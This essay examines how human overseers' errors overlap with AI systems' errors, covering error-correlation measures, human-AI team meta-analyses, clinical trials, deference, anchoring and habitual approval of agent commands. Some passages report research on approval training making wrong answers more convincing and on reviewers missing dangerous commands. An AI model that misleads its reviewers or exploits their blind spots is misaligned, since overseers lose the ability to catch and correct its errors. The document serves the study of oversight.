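People produce much of the data that AI systems learn from, including the labels that mark which answers are right. A model that learns to predict the majority's label will repeat the mistakes most annotators share, but not individual slips. If seven out of ten annotators mark a popular myth as true, the model will make the same mistake. When only one in ten makes an error, the other nine outvote it and the model doesn't learn it.

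People may also fail to notice when a label is wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and people missed 91% of the swaps. Wu then corrupted the data used to train reward models, which are trained on such preferences to score an AI's answers. The usual accuracy measure hardly changed, even when enough labels were wrong to halve the reward signal, so a developer who relied on it could miss the problem.

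Humans and AI systems also learn from the same sources. If a reviewer checks a claim against a web page that was in the AI's training data, the reviewer and the AI can both repeat the page's mistakes, just as Dietrich and List's jurors can all be misled by the same hair. Shared rules can have a similar effect. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), people and models formed plurals of invented words, and both sometimes wrote "sungi" as the plural of "sungus". People also made typing errors that the models did not.

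Optimizing an AI for human approval changes which of its errors remain. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which a reviewer would notice 70. Training on the reviewer's approval removes 60 of those 70 but only 5 of the other 30. The model now makes 35 errors, and the reviewer notices only 10 of them, or 29% instead of 70%. The model is more accurate but the reviewer is less useful, even though the model hasn't learned to deceive anyone. A reviewer who checks differently, for example by running code instead of reading it, may still catch many of the remaining errors.

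A stronger claim is that approval training teaches models to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training with human feedback raised approval much more than correctness, and that people missed more errors afterward. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll traced much of this result to major bugs in the training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the 2024 experiments are weak evidence of how often models trained this way actually mislead people.

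Approval training may not be the reason AI systems make similar mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on preference data, the average correlation between the models' errors as judges fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

### How to measure overlap fairly

A fair comparison gives the human and the AI the same items and information, and specifies whether the human judge is one person or a group. Groups of five physicians caught far more of the models' misses than single physicians did, so a team that will employ one reviewer should measure individual reviewers.

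Wrong reference answers can make independent judges' errors look correlated, because two judges who both answer such an item correctly are both marked wrong. Suppose two judges are each right on 95% of yes-or-no items, their errors are independent, and 3% of the reference answers are wrong. Each judge will appear to be right 92.3% of the time, and the correlation between their errors (phi) will appear to be 0.33 instead of 0. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference answers at random and found that the correlation barely changed. But they used small models that were right only 63% of the time, so wrong reference answers could account for only a small share of the models' apparent errors. The same number of wrong reference answers would matter much more for judges as accurate as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

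Reference answers can also hide shared mistakes if they come from the same kind of judge as the one being tested. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the estimate for the nine models. But the reference answer was the majority view of 100 such annotators, so any mistake most of them made counted as correct. Kohli avoided a newer test set because language models had supplied some of its reference answers, which creates the same problem for AI judges. Other questions may have no agreed answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models made very similar errors about the history of writing systems, but historians could reasonably dispute some of the reference answers, such as which scripts had a religious use.

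Even two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of yes-or-no items. *Error consistency* corrects for this chance agreement:

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Agreement here means that both judges are right or both are wrong. For two equally accurate judges, error consistency equals phi.

Neither measure considers whether two wrong judges gave the *same* wrong answer. This matters for oversight, because different wrong answers at least reveal that something is amiss. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), uses the same formula but counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also adjusts the chance level for the number of options and can use the probability that each model gives to every option. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option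 questions and both wrong on 10%. If we count only their chosen answers, the measures compare as follows:

| When both models are wrong, they give the same answer | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 60% of the time | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Never | 0.38 | 0.13 |

CAPA's chance level, like Kim and colleagues' baseline, assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If most people and models that don't know Australia's capital choose Sydney, their answers will match more often than chance predicts, even if they have nothing else in common. That overlap still affects a team that relies on their verdicts, but it may come from the question rather than from anything the judges share.

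Accurate judges make few errors, so measuring how much their errors overlap takes many items. Hossain and colleagues compared GPT, Claude and Grok on 400 items, but each model made only about 32 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for the overlap ran from 0.42 to 0.68. A team that wants to know whether a human could help its AI can save effort by asking people to judge cases the AI is known to have gotten wrong, without showing them its answers. Multiplying the share they get right by the AI's error rate gives the share of all cases in which a human could correct the AI. To estimate the risk that a human would introduce new errors, the team also needs people to judge cases the AI got right.

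## How often does a human-AI team beat its better member?

Humans and AI systems make different enough mistakes that a team could outperform both of its members. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that had measured a human alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task. On average, the teams did worse than their better member, but a large minority did better.

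### The 2024 meta-analysis

The researchers searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. A paper had to describe an original experiment in English, give numerical scores for the human, the AI and the team, and contain enough detail to calculate how much scores varied between participants. The 74 papers cover 106 experiments, which yield 370 comparisons because many tested several interfaces or used several measures.

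The experiments used different scales, such as accuracy, error and writing quality. Hedges' g converts them to a common unit:

g = c × (team's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

The standard deviation reflects how much participants differ from one another. The factor c corrects for the fact that differences tend to be overestimated in small experiments. It is about 0.96 with 20 participants and closer to 1 with more. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

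On average, human-AI teams performed worse than their better member (pooled g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than humans alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the team would score 2.3 points below its better member and 6.4 points above people working alone.

The same loss of accuracy can produce different values of g, depending on how many items each participant judges. Suppose a team is 5 points less accurate than the AI, and participants' true accuracy varies around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each participant judges 15 items, chance raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 13 points, and g is −0.39. If each judges 500, the standard deviation is 5.4 points and g is −0.93. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that some of their experiments used as few as 15 images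 and others as many as 500.

For overseers, the most relevant results are the 315 comparisons that measured decision accuracy. The team beat its better member in 140 of these, or 44%, though some of those wins will be luck. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that the true effects vary between comparisons with a standard deviation of about 1.1, almost five times the average loss. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of teams truly outperform their better member.

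### Which member was stronger

In the meta-analysis, the pooled g for teams against the AI alone was positive, at 0.30, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the meta-analysis, instead says that the average team did not surpass AI working alone. Teams did clearly worse only when compared with the stronger member in each experiment, and the results depend heavily on whether that was the human or the AI.

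| Stronger member alone | Comparisons | Team against human | Team against AI | Team against better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | +0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Human | 121 | +0.40 | +2.20 | +0.46 |
| All | 370 | +0.64 | +0.30 | −0.23 |

In the first two rows, the last column repeats an earlier comparison. The figures differ slightly because the researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each column.

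When the AI was stronger, the average team finished a little over halfway between the human's score and the AI's. When the human was stronger, the average team beat both. A team that only averaged its members' abilities could not do that, so people must have had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The experiment with hotel reviews and bird pictures fits this explanation, but most of the evidence comes from comparing experiments that also differ in other ways.

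The overall average therefore depends on how often the AI was stronger than the participants, which was the case in two thirds of the comparisons. With an even split, the two group averages would give an overall g of about −0.04. If the AI were stronger in nine comparisons out of ten, they would give −0.44. The same bell-curve calculation, applied to the 249 comparisons in which the AI was stronger (first row), suggests that about a third of those teams truly outperform the AI.

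In the referee reports published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one referee wanted the results for cases where the human was stronger kept separate from those where the AI was stronger. Another thought "synergy" was the wrong word for a team that beats only the human. The referee argued that if a strong AI improves a weaker person's performance, Google or PowerPoint could do the same. The researchers adopted the suggested word, "augmentation".

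### Decisions, creative tasks and explanations

Teams did worse than their better member on tasks that involved making a decision (g = −0.27), but not on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (g = +0.19, interval −0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, although only 34 comparisons involved creation.

Part of this difference may come from which member was stronger. In creative tasks, teams beat the AI by 1.07 and humans by only 0.52, which suggests that the human was usually the stronger member. This may also help explain the gap between yes-or-no decisions (−0.53) and decisions with more than two options (+0.11). Teams did slightly worse than the AI on yes-or-no decisions and much better than the AI when there were more options. Overseers mostly make yes-or-no decisions, so the −0.53 figure is closer to their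 situation.

Neither explaining the AI's answer nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. An earlier, smaller meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), also found little benefit from explanations. People who received AI advice with explanations outperformed unaided people by 0.59, but they outperformed people who received advice alone by only 0.07, which was not distinguishable from zero.

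Explanations may help only people who can find out whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis had told participants the correct answers as they went along. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback. Among comparisons with explanations, the g against the better member was −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. The +0.30 estimate comes from 24 comparisons and has an interval of −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Overseers may also have to wait a long time for the correct answer, or never learn it.

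### How far the 2024 result reaches

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The average loss therefore reflects this kind of assistance and is little evidence about hybridisation, in which a statistical rule combines independent human and AI judgments. Berger and colleagues point out that gains from hybridisation are well documented, as in the image study by Steyvers and colleagues.

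Only three experiments divided the work between the human and the AI in advance:

- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback about individual patients, which it used in its assessments. The therapists alone were right 75% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the combination 93%.
- An AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and left the rest to people. People alone were right 67% of the time, the AI alone 75%, and the combination 84%.
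- An AI drafted summaries that people then edited. On a seven-point quality scale, people alone scored 5.8, the AI alone 4.7, and the combination 5.5.

Two of the three beat their better member, but the pooled g of 0.22 has an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

Publication bias probably doesn't explain the average loss. When journals favor positive results, small experiments tend to report larger gains than big ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern in the comparisons with humans alone but not in those with the better member. The 0.64 estimate for the comparisons with humans alone may therefore be too high.

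A referee for Vaccaro and colleagues' paper objected that average accuracy hides the value of catching rare, serious errors. The referee expected that teams would rarely beat their better member on average as AI improved, but didn't think this would make human supervision pointless. In the final version, Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that a human could be worth including to catch those rare errors, even if the AI were more accurate and cheaper.

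*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the AI systems in these experiments predate frontier language models and that most were closer to classifiers. In 65 of the 370 comparisons, researchers supplied the "AI" output themselves instead of using a working AI.

Teams' results against their better member seemed to improve over time. The g for this comparison rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect in either direction. People's gain over working alone stayed at about 0.6 from 2020 to 2022, while the team's g against the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. We would expect this pattern if later experiments more often paired people with an AI weaker than themselves, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that people had become better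 at using AI.

### Experiments with generative AI

The improvement did not carry over to generative AI. *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that teams did better than humans alone (average g = 0.53) but worse than their better member (average g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18, 54 experiments). Leaving out eight outliers reduces the loss to g = −0.20.

The interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so these results don't show that teams have become worse. Stronger AI systems could produce a larger average loss even if people used them just as well as before. If the 2024 averages still held for comparisons where the human was stronger and for those where the AI was stronger, an overall g of −0.35 would mean the AI was the stronger member in about 81% of comparisons, up from 67%.

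Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over humans alone, unlike in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments that share one feature often share others.

*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of AI judgment under limited human oversight. AI agents found the papers, decided which qualified and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% on full papers. However, the researchers warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

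### Doctors with language models

Randomized trials in medicine show how much of a strong AI's advantage people gain by using it. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult written cases of kidney disease to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. An answer counted as right if the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one. One group worked without AI. The other group gave their own diagnoses, then saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise their answers.

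The doctors without AI were right 37.2% of the time, those with AI 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone 77.1%. Of 69 answers that the doctors got right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion from the AI. The doctors with AI did worse than GPT-5 alone because they often rejected its correct suggestions. In 178 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor corrected the answer in only 85 of them.

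Before seeing any suggestions, the doctors in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. Chance differences between the groups may explain some of this gap, but people who expect help may also put less effort into their first answer. Measured from first to final answers, the gain from AI would be 32 points, while the comparison between groups gives 20.

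Other trials show a similar shortfall. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested two ways for doctors to collaborate with an AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour with or without a language model. The last column of the table shows the share of the gap between the doctors' score and the AI's score that the team closed.

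| Trial | Doctors without the AI | Doctors with the AI | AI alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease, 2026 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| Two collaborative workflows, 2026 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | 47% and 67% |
| General diagnosis, 2024 | 74% | 76% | about 90% | 13% |

In the two diagnosis trials from 2026, doctors used the AI's help much better than in the 2024 trial, but every team still scored below the AI alone. How the doctors worked with the AI may explain part of the difference. In the kidney trial, every doctor saw a ready-made suggestion for each case, and the group without AI had no other resources to consult. In the 2024 trial, both groups could use conventional references.

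Some gains over unaided doctors are much larger. Bentegeac and colleagues mention a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model, compared with 42.6% without one. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model found the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. These results show only that people did better with a model than without one, not that they did better than the model alone.

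Advice sometimes helps even less. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a model's standard answer to radiology cases were 5.0 points more accurate than those without advice. Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

All of these trials used written or prepared cases, which may exaggerate the AI's lead. Such cases present the relevant facts in order and have a single diagnosis, while a doctor on a ward works with fragmentary information. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies, which found that language models beat humans in 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Doctors who were less accurate than the AI in these trials may therefore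 still be the better member of the team when diagnosing real patients.

### What separates winning teams from losing ones

Campagner and colleagues sorted the individual decisions in seven clinical studies by whether the clinician's first diagnosis, the AI's advice and the clinician's final diagnosis were right. From these counts, we can work out exactly where each team gained or lost. The accounting identity from earlier assumed a team that never departs from a verdict its members agree on. Without that assumption, the identity needs one more term:

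team − AI = (sided with the human rightly − sided with the human wrongly) + net gain from abandoning agreed verdicts

team − human = (sided with the AI rightly − sided with the AI wrongly) + net gain from abandoning agreed verdicts

The last term is the number of times the clinician found the right answer after both members had been wrong, minus the number of times the clinician changed a right answer they shared to a wrong one. If a team never changes an answer its members agree on, this term is zero, and the team beats both members exactly when the difference in brackets is positive in both equations, so siding correctly in one direction is not enough. In all seven studies, clinicians who switched to the AI's diagnosis were usually right to do so, but only three of the teams beat both members.

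| Study | AI | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Sided with human: right / wrong | Sided with AI: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart ECG | simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Bowel lesions, endoscopy | simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
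| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |
| Spinal X-rays | real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |

The colorectal study contrasts most clearly with the knee study. When the endoscopists overruled the AI on a lesion, they were right almost four times as often as they were wrong, and the team scored about 3 points higher than its better member.

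Judging by the counts, the teams in the four losing studies fell short because clinicians rejected too much of the AI's good advice, like the doctors in the kidney trial. When the clinicians were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their wrong diagnosis 59% to 84% of the time, compared with 23% in the colorectal study, where the team won. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the four losing studies a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can make people rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors. But clinicians in those studies corrected plenty of the AI's errors. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their diagnosis 85% to 91% of the time, compared with only 64% for the colorectal endoscopists.

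This kind of stubbornness causes more errors when the AI is strong, because the human is wrong in more of the disagreements. The team can still beat the AI, though. Measured in number of decisions, the AI's lead was largest in the study of bleeding risk, where it scored 83% and the clinicians 73%. If those clinicians had kept their right and wrong diagnoses at the same rates as the colorectal endoscopists, the team would have corrected the AI 310 times and wrongly overruled it 239 times. The clinicians also lost a net 49 correct decisions by abandoning verdicts they had shared with the AI. Even after subtracting those, the team would have beaten the AI by about 0.4 percentage points.

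When the human is the stronger member, a team can reject much of the AI's correct advice and still be more accurate than the human alone. In the colitis study, clinicians rejected 345 of the 519 suggestions that would have corrected their errors. Their accuracy still improved because they accepted the other 174 and switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one only 141 times.

Choosing between the endoscopists' and the AI's diagnoses explains only part of the colorectal team's gain. The endoscopists reached the right diagnosis 245 times after both they and the AI had been wrong, and abandoned a correct diagnosis they shared with the AI 173 times. The difference accounts for 72 of the 359 decisions by which the team beat the endoscopists' first answers. A second look at a video may correct some errors without the AI's help. All seven studies used the clinicians' first answers to measure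 the human alone, so the effect of a second look can't be separated from the value of the advice. If clinicians also put less effort into a first answer because they know advice will follow, the human-alone scores are too low and the gains look larger than they are.

Both studies with a real AI showed a gain, compared with one of the five with a simulated AI. A simulated AI's errors depend on the researchers' choices, so they may not occur where a real system's would. But the human was also the stronger member in all three studies that showed a gain, while the AI was stronger in the other four. Seven studies are too few to separate these two explanations, especially since the three with simulated endoscopy advice drew on the same pool of 274 medical professionals. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from only seven orthopedists and 12 images.

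## How does seeing the AI's answer change the human's?

In nearly all of these experiments, people saw the AI's answer before giving their final one. The four-cell table describes two judges who work separately, but people who have seen the AI's verdicts may adopt some of them as their own.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the human 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the human adopts the AI's verdict on a random half of the items and judges the rest as before, the human's accuracy rises to 85%, the average of 90% on the copied items and 80% on the others. But the human can correct the AI only on the items they still judge, so the share of all items where the human is right and the AI is wrong falls from 8% to 4%.

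| Share of items copied | Human accuracy | Opportunity | Risk | phi | Accuracy when the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 8% | 18% | 0 | 97% |
| 25% | 82.5% | 6% | 13.5% | 0.20 | 95% |
| 50% | 85% | 4% | 9% | 0.42 | 93% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 2% | 4.5% | 0.68 | 91% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 90% |

A manager who tested only the human would see steady improvement down the table. Over the same rows, the human corrects the AI less and less, and agreement between them becomes weaker evidence that they are right.

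Copying the AI's answer does less damage if people choose well when to do it. An experiment therefore has to measure how people respond to both right and wrong advice.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much an AI's suggestions can shift human labels toward its own. Their 410 online workers marked which themes appeared in excerpts from community conversations, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Five workers labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. When workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them.

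The suggestions also made the workers' labels more alike. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Because the workers saw the same suggestions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, like that of the voters with an opinion leader in Boland and colleagues' model. When the researchers scored GPT-4 against the labels it had influenced, its average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.79, compared with 0.47 against the independent labels. Themes are partly a matter of opinion, so the influenced labels were not necessarily worse, but they could no longer serve as an independent check on GPT-4.

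### Deference

Deference means adopting another judge's verdict instead of one's own. Researchers call it automation bias when deference leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss problems the machine doesn't flag.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two thirds of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others. People without the chatbot were right 45.8% of the time. People who could consult it were right 71.0% of the time when it gave the right answer and 31.5% of the time when it gave the wrong one.

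Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The second figure overstates copying, because many people would have reached the same tempting wrong answer by themselves. A better estimate, based on the accuracy figures and assuming the chatbot affected answers only by being copied, is that people gave up 31% of the answers they would have gotten right and replaced 46% of those they would have gotten wrong. They could tell good advice from bad somewhat, but not well. Their overall score was about 51%, slightly better than without the chatbot, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

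Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not fall significantly among those who got more wrong answers from it. A team that uses the human's confidence to settle disagreements would be relying on confidence that the AI had inflated.

In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each problem whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the control group, and were also slightly more willing to follow its right answers. This is better than general suspicion, which would have made them less willing to follow right answers too. The experiment does not show whether the payment or the feedback helped, because these participants received both.

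AI advice can also make overseers less likely to say "I don't know", an answer that alerts the team that an item needs another look. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which advice reduced the share of such answers by about 16 percentage points and accuracy by about 18. Raising the stakes did not significantly change either effect.

Professional training doesn't necessarily prevent deference. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose suggestions had none. This comparison doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI.

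Research on automation bias began with aircraft cockpits. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events that it failed to report (errors of omission) and followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which were always accurate, contradicted them (errors of commission). Both kinds of error can happen when a person works with an AI fact-checker. For example, the person may not check a sentence that the AI didn't flag.

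A 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues found a very large effect in mammography. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a category they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system seem trustworthy, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
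|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The study is weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a clinic, because the researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong.

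Some studies find much less deference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Many of the nine used online workers who knew little about the task and had little reason to check the advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably.

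Results from clinics are also more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of their patients. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale, though it doesn't show how they would have responded to a wrong one.

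### Anchoring

A person can also move partway toward the AI's answer. Anchoring is the tendency to move one's own judgment toward a value or verdict seen first. For numerical estimates, researchers often measure how far people move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a reviewer first estimates that 40 of a chatbot's answers contain errors, sees the AI's estimate of 70, and settles on 55, the weight of advice is 15/30 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the reviewer ignored the advice, and 1 means that the reviewer fully adopted the AI's estimate.

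Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. On average, the AI improved their estimates. But in about 7% of the assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Some of those changes might have happened without the AI, since people don't repeat their estimates exactly.

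In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the AI's figure had nearly as much weight as their own earlier one. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring bias, though they also note that moving about halfway toward independent, well-intentioned advice is generally rational. The AI's figure had more weight when the experts had less time. That could also be a bias, or a sensible response to the lower quality of their hurried estimates.

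When a human moves toward the AI's estimate, even rationally, the two judges become less independent. Suppose their errors are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 10 for the AI and 15 for the human. If the human always moves halfway toward the AI, the standard deviation of the human's error falls to 9.0, but its correlation with the AI's error rises to 0.55. A manager who then averages the two estimates will count the AI twice. In the example with 40 and 70, the average of the AI's 70 and the reviewer's revised 55 is 62.5, which gives the AI three quarters of the weight. That is close to the best weight for these two judges, but it would be far too much if the human were the more accurate one.

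People may revise their answers most on the items where they have the most to contribute. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 participants photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. They then saw an AI's recommendation, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. On average they moved seven percentage points toward the recommendation. They moved furthest when the AI contradicted an answer they had been nearly certain of, and less when they had been unsure.

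Bayes' rule gives the opposite pattern if the AI is equally reliable on every face. Suppose it is right 80% of the time. Someone who starts out 50% sure that a person is over 21 should move to 80% after an "Over 21" recommendation, a change of 30 points. Someone who starts at 5% should move only to about 17%. The participants' pattern would weaken the objections a team most needs, those of a human who is sure the AI is wrong. Part of this pattern may be reasonable, though, since people who put a slider at 0% or 100% are not always that certain.

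More time may help people move away from a wrong AI answer. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues trained 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course, and told them that an AI was 85% accurate. On eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers secretly reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants disagreed with these planted errors 48% of the time when they had ten seconds per case and 67% of the time when they had 25. Because no group worked without the AI, we can't tell whether the extra time reduced anchoring on the AI's answer or simply improved people's own predictions.

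On the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The reported accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on seven of those cases, or 25%. Even if every disagreement was justified, participants caught fewer than half of the AI's natural errors. The researchers had planted errors on cases where they expected people to know better, so a test with planted errors can make overseers look more capable than they are.

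### Approving by habit

Overseers can also stop checking the AI's answers. When an agent asks permission to run a command, it is in effect proposing the verdict "this is fine", and a person who approves out of habit copies that verdict every time. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its users by default before running commands or changing files. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this habitual approval "approval fatigue".

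Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. A better measure is how many of the dangerous commands the reviewer stops.

To measure this, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and changed the text of one permission request per session to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated classifier, which judges commands without asking the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The reported counts fill in all four cells:

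| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's is only about 0.09, so their errors were almost independent. But adding the testers to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, 0.6% of the total, because the testers missed nearly every command they should have stopped.

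Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with declining attention. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached a fiftieth request may have been quicker to approve from the start.

The company published these results to support a change in its product. The testers were also not protecting their own code, which probably made them less careful than real users. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier or the testers would stop a harmless one. Still, real users also have reasons to approve quickly, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

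Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Plans are less routine than commands and easier to judge against what the user wanted, but they may also be wrong more often, so we can't attribute the difference in rejection rates between plans and commands to attention alone.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An overseer can do worse after seeing the AI's verdict, even if they weigh it carefully. Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether a piece of code is flawed, and half of all pieces are. The reviewer runs a test that is right 80% of the time and reads an error report that is right 70% of the time, independently of the test. The reviewer should believe the test when the two conflict, which makes the reviewer right 80% of the time overall.

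Suppose the reviewer also sees a verdict from an AI, which is right 70% of the time only because it repeats the error report. The reviewer doesn't realize this and treats the verdict as a third, independent piece of evidence. The test is right 80% of the time, so the odds in its favor are 4 to 1. The odds in favor of the report are 7 to 3, but counting them twice gives 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1. When the test disagrees with the report, the reviewer therefore sides with the report and the AI, and accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

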